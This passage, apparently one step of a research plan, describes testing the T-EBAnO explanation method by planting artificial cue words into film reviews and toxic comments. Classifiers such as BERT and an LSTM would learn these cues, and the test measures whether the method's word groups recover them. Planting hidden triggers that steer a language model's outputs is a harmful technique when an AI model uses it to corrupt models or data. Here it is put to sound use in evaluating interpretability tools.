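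5. Plant cues of several kinds, including single words, ordered pairs and small words scattered through the text. Bastings and colleagues used BERT on film reviews and an LSTM with GloVe embeddings on toxic comments, which are also T-EBAnO's two main test cases, so their procedure needs little adaptation. The planted label should contradict the rest of the text. Otherwise the classifier may keep its label after losing the cue, simply because the review supports that label anyway. T-EBAnO returns a set of words and not a ranking, so two scores are necessary: the share of the cue that the group contains, and the share of the group that belongs to the cue. A 14-word group that contains both words of a planted pair scores 100% on the first but only 14% on the second. Shuffled clusters should go through the same test, and if they recover the cue as well as the real ones do, the embeddings are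 not helping to find it.
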